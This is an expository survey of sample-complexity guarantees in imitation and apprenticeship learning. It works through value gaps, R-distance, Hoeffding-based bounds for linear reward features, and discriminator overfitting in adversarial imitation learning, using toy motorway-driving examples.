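# How many demonstrations are needed to guarantee performance across a family of reward functions

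## What a guarantee over a family of rewards promises

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task from recordings of someone or something that already does it. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function, a formula that scores every situation and action, and searches for the policy with the highest total score. For many tasks, nobody can write that formula confidently. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver has to balance considerations such as speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and avoiding needless lane changes. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could specify a reward function for driving well.

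The learner observes an expert without knowing the reward, and must do nearly as well as the expert under any reward in a stated family of candidates. This is easy when the family is small, but the guarantee then covers few rewards. If the family contains every conceivable reward, the learner must match the expert in every respect that could affect a reward. How many demonstrations the guarantee requires, and how fast that number grows with the family, are statistical questions.

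### The setting

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state (the positions and speeds of the cars on the road), the agent takes an action (brake, change lane), and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. These probabilities and the distribution of the starting state make up the dynamics. A policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. A reward function r assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers.

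There are two common ways to add up rewards into a return. Abbeel and Ng use the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ just below 1. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 rewards between 0 and 1 give returns between 0 and 100. The finite-horizon return adds the rewards of H steps without discounting. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) uses this return. Dividing by 1/(1 − γ) or by H puts every return between 0 and 1, and the toy numbers below use that scale. The scale matters when comparing theorems, because at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 after dividing is an error of 1 before dividing. J(π; r) denotes the expected return of policy π under reward r.

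Some problems have only one step. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that sees a context, such as a question, and gives a response, such as an answer. The response does not affect later contexts, and the return is its reward.

The expert, or demonstrator, is the policy that generated the recordings. It need not be optimal. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to do well under the unknown reward, even if it doesn't succeed. A demonstration is one independent recorded trajectory of the expert or, in a one-step problem, one context with the expert's response. The learner never observes a reward.

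The running example is a car on a motorway with three candidate rewards, for speed, distance to the car in front, and comfort. Each reward is between 0 and 1 at every step. The numbers in the example are invented.

| Test reward | Expert's expected return | Average over the demonstrations | Learner's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Distance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
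| Comfort | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Nobody can observe the first column of numbers. The demonstrations give the second column, and the third can be computed from the learner's policy if the dynamics are known.

### Value gap and R-distance

The value gap between the expert E and the learner L under a test reward r is J(E; r) − J(L; r), the amount by which the learner falls short. The gap is negative when the learner does better than the expert. In the example it is −0.08 for speed, 0.05 for distance and −0.02 for comfort, so this learner drives faster and more smoothly than the expert but follows too closely.

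The reward family R is the set of test rewards on which the learner must do nearly as well as the expert. The R-distance is the largest value gap over the family, here 0.05. A uniform guarantee at accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ means that the R-distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the demonstrations.

The name "R-distance" comes from *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which defines it for symmetric families, meaning those that contain −r whenever they contain r. For these families it is an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference, over a class of functions, between a function's averages under two distributions. Adding "speed is bad" to a family that contains "speed is good" raises the R-distance in the example from 0.05 to 0.08, because the learner now loses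 by driving faster than the expert. Without symmetry, the R-distance is not a metric in general, as *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) notes, and a value of zero or below means the learner does at least as well as the expert on every reward in the family.

The one-sided guarantee can help a lot when the expert is poor. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) used a driving simulator with an expert that drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. An algorithm that matched the expert's averages reproduced its 2.23 collisions per second. Their own algorithm, which used the information that collisions are bad and only had to do no worse than the expert, had none. Both guarantees are relative to the expert, so an algorithm with no value gap to a bad driver may still drive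 badly.

The guarantee also covers rewards beyond those listed in the family. The value gap is linear in r, so a learner within ε of the expert on speed, distance and comfort is within ε on every weighted average of them. The guarantee weakens for rewards that are not such averages. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that a policy no worse than the expert in the worst case over a class of cost functions is no worse on the unknown true cost, provided that the true cost is in the class. If the true reward differs from some member of the family by up to η at every step, the learner's and expert's returns can each shift by η on the 0-to-1 scale, so the value gap can reach ε + 2η. The guarantee does not cover behavior that no member measures, such as whether the car signals before it changes lanes.

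The test reward with the largest gap also works as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point about the function Abbeel and Ng call a reward in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Later methods train such a classifier, called the discriminator, against the policy.

### One unknown reward, or all of them at once

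A guarantee over a family of rewards R can be weak or strong. In the weaker form, the true reward is fixed before the demonstrations are drawn and kept hidden. For each r in R separately, the probability of a value gap above ε must be at most δ. In the stronger, uniform form, the probability that at least one reward in R has a gap above ε must be at most δ. Chakraborty and Ma define both, calling the weaker one standard evaluation and the stronger one robust evaluation.

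The learner has the same information under both guarantees and outputs a single policy, but the guarantees differ in how failures may be distributed across training runs. If training is repeated 100 times, each time on fresh demonstrations, the policy might fail on speed in 5 runs, on distance in another 5, and on comfort in yet another 5. At δ = 0.05 the weaker guarantee holds, since each reward fails in only 5 of the 100 runs. The uniform guarantee does not, because 15 of the 100 policies fail on at least one reward. With a thousand rewards, every policy could fail on at least one, even if failures on any given reward were still rare.

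Which guarantee a user needs depends on when the reward is chosen. If a regulator inspects the finished policy and then picks the criterion on which it looks weakest, only the uniform guarantee applies. The same is true when several people with different criteria must share one policy. Abbeel and Ng's theorem already gives a uniform guarantee, since its conclusion holds for any true reward on the same draw of demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma use lower bounds to show how many more demonstrations the uniform guarantee needs.

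### The two-term inequality

Let Ĵ(E; r) be the average return of the demonstrations under r, the middle column of the table. For any test reward, add and subtract it:

J(E; r) − J(L; r) = [J(E; r) − Ĵ(E; r)] + [Ĵ(E; r) − J(L; r)].

The first bracket is at most the estimation error, defined as the largest absolute difference, over the family, between the expert's true expected return and its average over the demonstrations. The second bracket is at most the worst gap measured on the demonstrations. Both limits hold for every r, including the one with the largest true gap, and therefore

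R-distance ≤ worst gap measured on the demonstrations + estimation error.

In the example, the measured gaps are −0.05, 0.03 and −0.01, so the worst measured gap is 0.03. The estimation error, which comes from speed, is also 0.03. The inequality therefore gives an upper bound of 0.06 on the true worst gap, whose true value is 0.05.

Probability enters the inequality only through the estimation error, which is random because the demonstrations are. The learner's policy does not appear in that term, so chance can distort only the expert's averages, one for each test reward. The inequality therefore still holds if the learner looks at the demonstrations first and then chooses from a policy class of any size, whether a small table or a large neural network. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a larger model class needs more data because some member of it may fit the sample by chance.

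*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) makes essentially this argument for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator of images or other data trains against a discriminator. Its bound holds regardless of the size of the generator class and includes a factor of two, which is easy to derive. Suppose the expert's own policy is available and training comes within η of the smallest measured worst gap that any available policy attains. The expert's measured worst gap is at most the estimation error, so the learner's is at most the estimation error plus η. The learner's R-distance can exceed its measured worst gap by at most the estimation error, so it is at most η plus twice the estimation error.

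The factor of two reflects the fact that, in training, a learner can score better on the demonstrations than the expert would. In the table, a policy with expected returns of exactly 0.73, 0.78 and 0.61 has a measured worst gap of zero, while the expert's own is 0.03, yet the policy's true gap on distance is 0.02. Swamy and colleagues describe a small environment in which the expert always takes the same action and lands in either of two states with equal probability. If the recordings happen to show the second state more often, a learner that matches the recorded frequencies will sometimes take a wrong action that the expert never took, because that brings its own frequencies closer to the recorded ones.

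If no available policy matches the expert, the smallest attainable R-distance is added to the bound, and more demonstrations do not shrink it. Christiano's essay gives an example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do well, so the discriminator ends up using stars to tell the two apart. For instance, the expert might get 0.8 on score and 0.5 on stars, while the learner can get either 0.8 and 0 or 0.35 and 0.1. The worst gaps are then 0.5 for the first policy and 0.45 for the second. Minimising the worst gap selects the second policy, which gives up more than half of the score to gain 0.1 on stars. Whether that is a fault depends on whether anyone cares about stars, and the guarantee allows for that possibility because the family includes rewards that value them.

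All of this assumes that J(L; r) can be computed, which is possible when the dynamics are known. Otherwise the learner's returns must also be estimated, which adds a second error. In a one-step problem, the distribution of contexts plays the role of the dynamics. Chakraborty and Ma leave that distribution unknown and instead obtain their guarantees using a learner that updates after each demonstration.

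### Demonstrations, interaction and computation

An imitation method uses demonstrations and computing time, and may also run its own episodes in the environment. The amounts can be very different. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tabulates earlier results with separate columns for demonstrations and episodes. Behaviour cloning, which fits a model to predict the expert's action in each state, uses no episodes. One method for small state spaces and deterministic experts needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations but 1/ε² episodes.

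Demonstrations can also substitute for knowledge of the dynamics. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to infer unknown dynamics from the expert's trajectories alone, but the number of trajectories it requires grows with the cube of the number of states. Each round of Syed and Schapire's main algorithm, like each round of Abbeel and Ng's, solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for one reward and then evaluates the resulting policy. Using fewer rounds reduces computation time but doesn't change the number of trajectories required.

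From here on, sample complexity means only the number of demonstrations that is sufficient, or that every method needs, to reach accuracy ε with confidence 1 − δ.

### Measuring the size of a family

By the two-term inequality, the number of demonstrations needed depends on how fast the estimation error falls as demonstrations are added. That rate depends on how many different averages must be estimated accurately at once from the demonstrations. The theorems use several measures of this number.

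For a finite family, the measure is the log-cardinality, the natural logarithm of the number of rewards. It is about 1.1 for three rewards, 6.9 for a thousand, and 13.8 for a million, so squaring the size of the family doubles the measure. The logarithm appears because the chance that one average is off by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

An infinite family can be handled through its covering number, the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every member to within a given error at every state and action. Suppose a passenger has a preferred speed c, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the reward is 1 − |speed − c|. Two such rewards, with preferences c and c′, never differ by more than |c − c′|. Every member is therefore within 0.1 of one of the five rewards with c = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Four functions would not be enough, so the covering number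 at error 0.1 is 5. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the covering number to 50 and its natural logarithm from 1.6 to 3.9. If the demonstrations are accurate to within t on these approximating functions, they are accurate to within t plus twice the covering error on the whole family.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise. Each of m demonstrations gets a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each function, its value on each demonstration is multiplied by that demonstration's sign, and the products are averaged over the m demonstrations. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the largest average in the family. (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use 2/m instead of 1/m, which doubles every figure.) If the family contains only the constant functions 1 and −1, and there are two demonstrations, the largest average is 1 when the signs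 agree, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. The complexity is therefore 0.5, and with 100 demonstrations it is about 0.08. If the family instead contains every function with values between −1 and 1, and no two demonstrations are alike, then for any set of signs some function matches them all, so the complexity is 1 however many demonstrations there are.

When the family contains all rewards with values between 0 and 1, the R-distance is the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over states and actions. This is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. For example, if the expert is in the left, middle and right lanes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the learner with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance between these lane distributions is 0.1. A reward of 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere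 has a value gap of 0.1, and no other reward in that range that depends only on the lane has a larger gap.

The two-term inequality can be vacuous for a family this large. If positions and steering angles vary continuously, no recorded moment recurs exactly. One member of the family assigns a reward of 1 to the recorded moments and 0 to all others. Its average over the demonstrations is 1, but the expert's true expected return under it is 0, so the estimation error is 1 however many demonstrations are recorded.

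## Linear rewards and the logarithm of the feature count, 2004 to 2010

The earliest guarantees avoid that failure by keeping the reward family small. A designer first lists k features, which are functions that give each state a number between 0 and 1. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be the car's speed as a fraction of the limit. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), and that the learner knows the features but not the weights. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the reward stays between −1 and 1.

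### Feature expectations

The feature expectation μᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of feature i when policy π acts:

μᵢ(π) = E[φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …].

The feature expectation μᵢ(π) is the return that π would earn if feature i were the whole reward. Because expectations add, the return under any weights is w₁μ₁(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π). Two policies with the same k feature expectations therefore have equal returns under every reward in the family, even if they choose different actions in every state.

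The value gap is the same weighted sum of the k differences μᵢ(E) − μᵢ(L). If the largest of these differences in absolute value is d, the gap is at most d, because the absolute weights add up to at most 1. A reward that puts its whole weight, +1 or −1, on the feature with the largest absolute difference reaches d exactly. The R-distance over this infinite family is therefore the largest of the k absolute differences.

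If the weights must also be non-negative and add up to exactly 1, the R-distance is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) bases its algorithm on this fact.

The same reasoning applies to the estimation error. The demonstrations give k averages, one per feature, and the estimation error for the whole family is the largest of the k errors. Once the k averages are accurate, every weighted sum of them is accurate too, so no further demonstrations are needed.

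### Two bounds on the number of demonstrations

In their Theorem 2, Abbeel and Ng give a number of trajectories m that suffices for a uniform guarantee at accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

Three years later Syed and Schapire proved a similar guarantee, also numbered Theorem 2, with

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most ε/3.

Both logarithms are natural. The product ε(1 − γ) is the permitted gap when returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value ε′ = ε/3 applies only when there are no other errors, such as those from cutting trajectories short or solving a reinforcement learning problem approximately. Otherwise, ε′ is one third of what remains after subtracting those errors from ε.

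With ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and no other errors, the formulas give these numbers of trajectories:

| Features k | Abbeel and Ng, 2004 | Syed and Schapire, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,900 | 8,600 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 6,400 | 16 million | 22,000 |

Increasing the number of features from 64 to 6,400 multiplies the 2004 bound by almost 160 and the 2007 bound by about 1.6. With fewer than nine features, the 2004 bound is smaller because its constant is smaller.

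The 2007 number follows from two standard facts. By Hoeffding's inequality, if m independent quantities all lie in an interval of width b, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²/b²). Each demonstration supplies one such quantity per feature, the feature's discounted total along the trajectory. The steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so even a thousand-step trajectory supplies only one quantity per feature.

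Syed and Schapire let features range from −1 to 1. After multiplication by 1 − γ, the totals lie in an interval of width 2, so the probability that a given feature's average is off by more than t is at most 2·exp(−mt²/2). The second fact, the union bound, is that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any of the k averages is off by more than t is therefore at most 2k·exp(−mt²/2), even if the features are strongly correlated. This is at most δ when m ≥ (2/t²)·ln(2k/δ), and substituting t = ε′(1 − γ) gives the formula in the theorem.

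In the example, doubling the number of features k adds about 1,250 trajectories whether k starts at 64 or 6,400, because k appears only inside the logarithm.

The division by 3 allows for three errors of size ε′. The estimation error counts twice, for the same reason as the factor of two in the previous section, and the third error comes from stopping the optimisation early. In both theorems, halving ε quadruples the number of trajectories. Neither theorem shows that the logarithm is necessary, a question that the lower bounds of 2026 address. Later work on one-step problems obtains faster rates in ε.

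### Where the 2004 bound loses a factor of k

Abbeel and Ng also use Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. The extra factor of k arises because their algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's in Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If each of the k averages is off by t, this distance is t√k. To keep it below ε/2, the proof requires each average to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). The number of demonstrations grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so the √k becomes a factor of k.

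If the error on every feature is of size t, no reward in the family can produce a value gap of t√k. With 64 features, a gap that large would require a weight of 1/8 on each feature, and the absolute weights would add up to 8 rather than 1. The 2004 proof therefore covers a larger family than the theorem needs, namely all rewards whose squared weights add up to at most 1.

Citing a personal communication from Abbeel, Syed and Schapire write that they believe this part of their analysis also applies to the 2004 algorithm, so they do not claim the smaller number of demonstrations as an improvement. A short argument supports this belief when some policy has exactly the feature expectations estimated from the demonstrations. The 2004 algorithm then finds a policy within ε/2 of those estimates in Euclidean distance, and so within ε/2 on every feature. If the estimates are also within ε/2 of the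 expert's true values on every feature, the learned policy is within ε of the expert on each one. This takes 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories, which is about 1,600 for 64 features and 2,500 for 6,400.

However, random error can make the estimates unattainable. The policy nearest in Euclidean distance may then be much further off on one feature, and the short argument fails. Choosing the policy whose largest difference on any single feature is smallest avoids this, because the two-term inequality then applies directly.

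How fast the number of demonstrations grows with k therefore depends on the limit placed on the weights. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, let each weight range from −1 to 1. The R-distance is then the sum of the absolute differences over all features, and their bound grows as k² log k.

| Limit on the weights | R-distance between expert and learner | Growth of the bound | Largest possible reward per step |
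|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values add up to at most 1 | Largest difference on one feature | log k | 1 |
| Squares add up to at most 1 | Euclidean distance | k log k | √k |
| Each between −1 and 1 | Sum of absolute differences | k² log k | k |

The last column explains the difference between the rows. If every weight can be as large as 1, the reward in a single step can reach k. Dividing the reward by k puts it in the family of the top row, but the learner must then be accurate to within ε/k. Since the number of demonstrations grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, the learner needs k² times as many.

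This also limits what a designer can achieve by adding features. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, suppose each cell has one feature, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. The 2007 formula gives about 24,000 trajectories for these 16,384 features, but only for rewards whose weights add up to at most 1. A reward of 1 throughout a block of 256 cells has weights that add up to 256, so the guaranteed gap grows from 0.1 to 25.6, which guarantees nothing because no gap can exceed 1. The number of demonstrations grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but a reward that is large on many features at once still needs many more demonstrations.

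### The 2004 algorithm and its experiments

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights, with squares summing to at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points. If the margin is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies and repeats. A simpler version replaces the support vector machine with a geometric projection.

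When the algorithm ends, every reward in the family has at least one policy in the collection that does nearly as well as the expert, but that policy may differ from reward to reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person could inspect the collection and choose one. The algorithm can instead combine the policies into a mixture, which picks one at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the averages of its members' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each member. With suitable probabilities, a single mixture comes close to the expert on every feature, as a uniform guarantee requires.

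Abbeel and Ng tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. Each grid was divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature per region. A region's reward was zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng then rescaled the rewards to add up to 1 and discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded regions. The expert followed the optimal policy, and γ was 0.99.

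They compared five methods on between 1 and 100,000 expert trajectories, averaging the results over 20 grids. Two were versions of their own algorithm, one with all 64 features and the other with only the features of the rewarded regions. A third method copied the expert's action in any state that appeared in the demonstrations and acted at random elsewhere. The last two learned a single rule for each region. One chose each action as often as the expert had there, and the other always took the expert's most frequent action.

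Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed only a few trajectories to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than the other methods. The version that knew which regions carried a reward needed even fewer. The methods with one rule per region did better than copying the expert at first but never reached the expert's performance, because one rule per region cannot represent the expert's policy.

The experiment favours the algorithm in two ways. The algorithm was given the dynamics of the grid and solved each reinforcement learning problem exactly, while copying used only the demonstrations. Its score was the true return of the best policy in the collection, which a user without the reward could not identify. Each grid had only one true reward, so the experiment measured performance on that reward and did not test whether a guarantee holds uniformly across rewards.

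Even so, the gap between a few trajectories and the theorem's 100,000 is large, partly because of a property of these features. Each cell belongs to exactly one region, so a trajectory's 64 rescaled feature totals add up to 1. For such totals, the expected squared Euclidean error of an average over m trajectories is at most 1/m, however many regions there are. With 400 trajectories, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05, the level used in the 2004 proof when ε(1 − γ) = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each feature separately, does not use this relation between the features.

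In a driving simulator, the algorithm learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute recording. Some styles were deliberately dangerous, such as hitting as many cars as possible. Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies reproduced every style qualitatively. In the car-hitting style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, but the learned policy spent only 32%. Under a reward for driving in the middle lane, their performance would differ by about 0.15, even though the styles look alike.

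### A game between the policy and the reward

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a two-player game. One player picks a policy or a mixture of policies, and the other picks reward weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. The payoff is the learner's return minus the expert's return under those weights. The policy player maximises the payoff and the weight player minimises it, so the payoff when both play optimally, called the game value v*, is the negative of the smallest R-distance any mixture can achieve.

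By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same whichever player moves first. If the weights are chosen first, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and can always do at least as well as the expert, so the game value is never negative. It is positive when some mixture beats the expert on every feature, and the learner is then guaranteed at least the expert's return plus v* − ε.

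Non-negative weights mean the designer knows which direction of each feature is good. If the direction is uncertain, the designer can include both the feature and its negative. This takes no extra demonstrations, because the errors in their averages are the same size.

Syed and Schapire adapt the multiplicative-weights algorithm of Freund and Schapire, because solving the game directly would require a table with far too many columns, one for every deterministic policy. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the features. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weighted reward and compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's estimated ones. It then shifts weight from features on which the policy beats the expert to those on which it falls short. After T rounds, it outputs an equal mixture of all T policies.

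Suppose the demonstration averages for speed, distance and comfort are 0.73, 0.78 and 0.61, and the first policy achieves 0.90, 0.40 and 0.55. If 100 rounds are planned, the update changes the weights from one third each to 0.330 for speed, 0.337 for distance and 0.333 for comfort. The steps are small because each policy is an extreme response to the current weights, and only the average over many rounds has to be good.

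Each round's policy is optimal for that round's weights, so its payoff is at least the game value calculated from the demonstration averages. Under the multiplicative-weights rule, the average payoff over all T rounds exceeds the mixture's payoff on its worst feature by at most an amount proportional to √(ln k/T). The mixture's payoff on its worst feature is therefore close to the game value. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the 2004 algorithm. This logarithm comes from the update rule and affects only computing time, whereas the one in the number of demonstrations comes from the union bound.

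Each round still requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, study the same kind of game for more general reward classes. They prove that finding good policies by trial and error can take a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Starting the learner in states from the expert's demonstrations reduces this number to a polynomial per round, but small errors can then compound over the length of the task. When the dynamics are known and the problem is small, Syed and colleagues replace all the rounds with a single linear program. This was up to a hundred times faster in their experiments, and it produces one ordinary policy instead of a mixture. These changes affect computation but do not change the number of demonstrations needed.

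The game can also be played without demonstrations by setting the expert's feature expectations to zero, so that the objective becomes the learner's own return under the worst weights. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Without demonstrations, the learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. When the demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second, the 2004 method reproduced both the speed and the collision rate. The game-based method also drove fast, but had 0.5 collisions per second.

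The worst-case objective does not fully explain the medium speed. The collision and off-road features equalled 1/2 at best, while the speed feature was 1/2 at the slowest speed and 3/4 at medium speed. A slow car with no collisions would therefore have had the same lowest feature value, 1/2, as the medium-speed car. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, analysed how the algorithm chooses among strategies that are equally good in the worst case. Under some technical assumptions, the algorithm can find one that also takes advantage when the other player does not choose the worst possible weights.

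### Larger problems

In later algorithms for problems with too many states to enumerate, the number of demonstrations needed still grows with the logarithm of the number of features. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) uses non-negative reward weights that add up to 1 and multiplies returns by 1 − γ. Its algorithm needs 8 log(4k/δ)/ε² expert trajectories for k features. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 6,800 trajectories for 64 features and 10,500 for 6,400.

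Their learner has no model of the dynamics but can sample a next state from a simulator for any state and action. The number of simulator calls grows with the number of functions used to approximate how often the learner visits each state and action, and does not depend on the number of states. If those functions cannot represent a good policy, the guarantee includes an extra error that more demonstrations do not reduce.

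### Rewards outside the linear family

Abbeel and Ng note that if the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest residual. Syed and Schapire account for this in their theorem by subtracting 2ε_R/(1 − γ) from ε before dividing by 3, where ε_R is an upper bound on the residual.

At γ = 0.99, the running value ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 10. A residual of 0.01 per step uses up 2 of the 10, which raises the number of trajectories needed for 64 features from 14,000 to 22,000. A residual of 0.05 uses up all 10, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of demonstrations. Going from 64 to 6,400 features also raises the number to about 22,000, so adding features is worthwhile if it removes even a small residual. The designer still has to find features that remove it with weights that add up to 1.

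*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010) dropped the linear assumption and required only that the reward in any state lie between 0 and a maximum R_max. The learner uses behaviour cloning, with a separate classifier for each time step. If each classifier disagrees with the expert's action with probability at most e, the value gap over H steps is at most 2√e·H²·R_max. This limit holds for every bounded reward at once because the classification error does not depend on the reward.

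The square root comes from allowing for experts that sometimes act at random. Given any threshold e₁, a state is clear if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − e₁, and unclear otherwise. At each time step, the expert is in an unclear state with probability at most e/e₁. Clear states contribute at most e₁H²R_max to the value gap, and unclear states at most (e/e₁)H²R_max. Setting e₁ = √e makes these two limits equal and gives the bound.

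Syed and Schapire prove a second limit, 4eH³R_max + Δ, for an expert whose return is within Δ of the best possible. If such an expert chooses at random between two actions, both must be nearly optimal, so the classifier's choice between them matters little. In a task of 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires a classification error of at most 1 in 40,000 for an arbitrary expert, but only 1 in 4,000 for an optimal one. The weaker requirement does not extend to a whole family of reward functions, because an expert that is nearly optimal under one reward may be far from optimal under another.

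The feature count k does not appear in either limit. The number of demonstrations depends on how many the learner needs to learn an accurate classifier, which depends on the size of the class of classifiers it considers. That class must also contain a good approximation to the expert's policy, which matching feature expectations does not require.

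## What generative adversarial networks showed about discriminator capacity, 2014 to 2018

The linear guarantees depend on features that a designer chooses, and they weaken when the true reward is not a modest combination of those features. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) replaced the features with a neural network, the discriminator, which they trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. They rewarded the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classified as the expert's. This made the family of test rewards far larger. The idea came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), and research on GANs soon showed how much data such a family needs.

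### From chosen features to a trained discriminator

To avoid the limits of a linear class of cost functions (negative rewards), Ho and Ermon started from the largest possible class, all functions of state and action. A learner that does as well as the expert on all of them must match the expert's occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits, with later steps discounted.

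They also warned that a search over so large a class can easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and an exact match would keep the learner away from all of them for lack of data. Their remedy was a penalty on the cost function. The penalty still permits any cost that is negative everywhere, and it turns the search for the worst cost into a classification problem. A classifier D gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, and training increases

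E_L[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E_L is an average over the learner's pairs and E_E an average over the expert's. D therefore moves towards 1 on the learner's pairs and towards 0 on the expert's. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with −log D(s, a) as its reward, and the two steps alternate.

If D can be any function, the maximum of this expression is, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This divergence equals log 2 minus the smallest average log loss any classifier can achieve on an equal mix of pairs from the two measures. It is 0 when the measures are identical, because no classifier can then do better than outputting 1/2 everywhere, and log 2 (about 0.69) when they do not overlap. The total variation distance is at most the square root of twice the divergence. A divergence of 0.005 therefore limits the value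 gap to 0.1 for every reward between 0 and 1, with returns scaled to the same range. With unlimited data, the method would give a uniform guarantee over all bounded rewards.

Ho and Ermon tested their adversarial method on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained on each task's true cost. Each recorded trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the method scored 4,516 from four trajectories, against 4,463 for the expert. Behaviour cloning scored −494 on the same data, and methods based on the linear classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire scored 734 and 1,008. On Ant, a four-legged walker, both linear methods did worse than random actions. On Reacher, an arm-control task, behaviour cloning did better than the adversarial method, scoring −11 from four trajectories against −67. Each score measures performance on a task's one true cost,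 so these results do not test a guarantee over a family of costs.

The discriminator had two hidden layers of 100 units. On HalfCheetah, where its input was 17 observation variables and 6 action variables, it had 12,601 parameters, assuming the usual bias terms and a single output. Four trajectories contain only about 200 state-action pairs, so the discriminator had more than 60 parameters per pair.

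### A reward that recognises the recordings

With unlimited capacity, the discriminator can memorise the data. When states vary continuously, the estimation error stays at 1 because the family includes a reward that is 1 at the recorded states and 0 everywhere else. Adding a thousand demonstrations does not reduce the error, because the family also includes a reward that is 1 at the new states.

The measured worst gap can then wrongly rank a learner with the expert's own policy below one that reproduces the recorded states, each as often as it occurs in the data.

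| Learner | Measured worst gap | True worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own policy | 1 | 0 |
| Replay of the recordings | 0 | 1 |

The replay's true gap of 1 comes from the opposite reward, which is 0 at the recorded states and 1 elsewhere. In many environments no policy can replay the recording exactly, because other cars move differently each time. Every policy with a continuous distribution over states then has a measured worst gap of 1, so the measured gap does not show which policy is better. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same problem, since it equals log 2 for every such policy.

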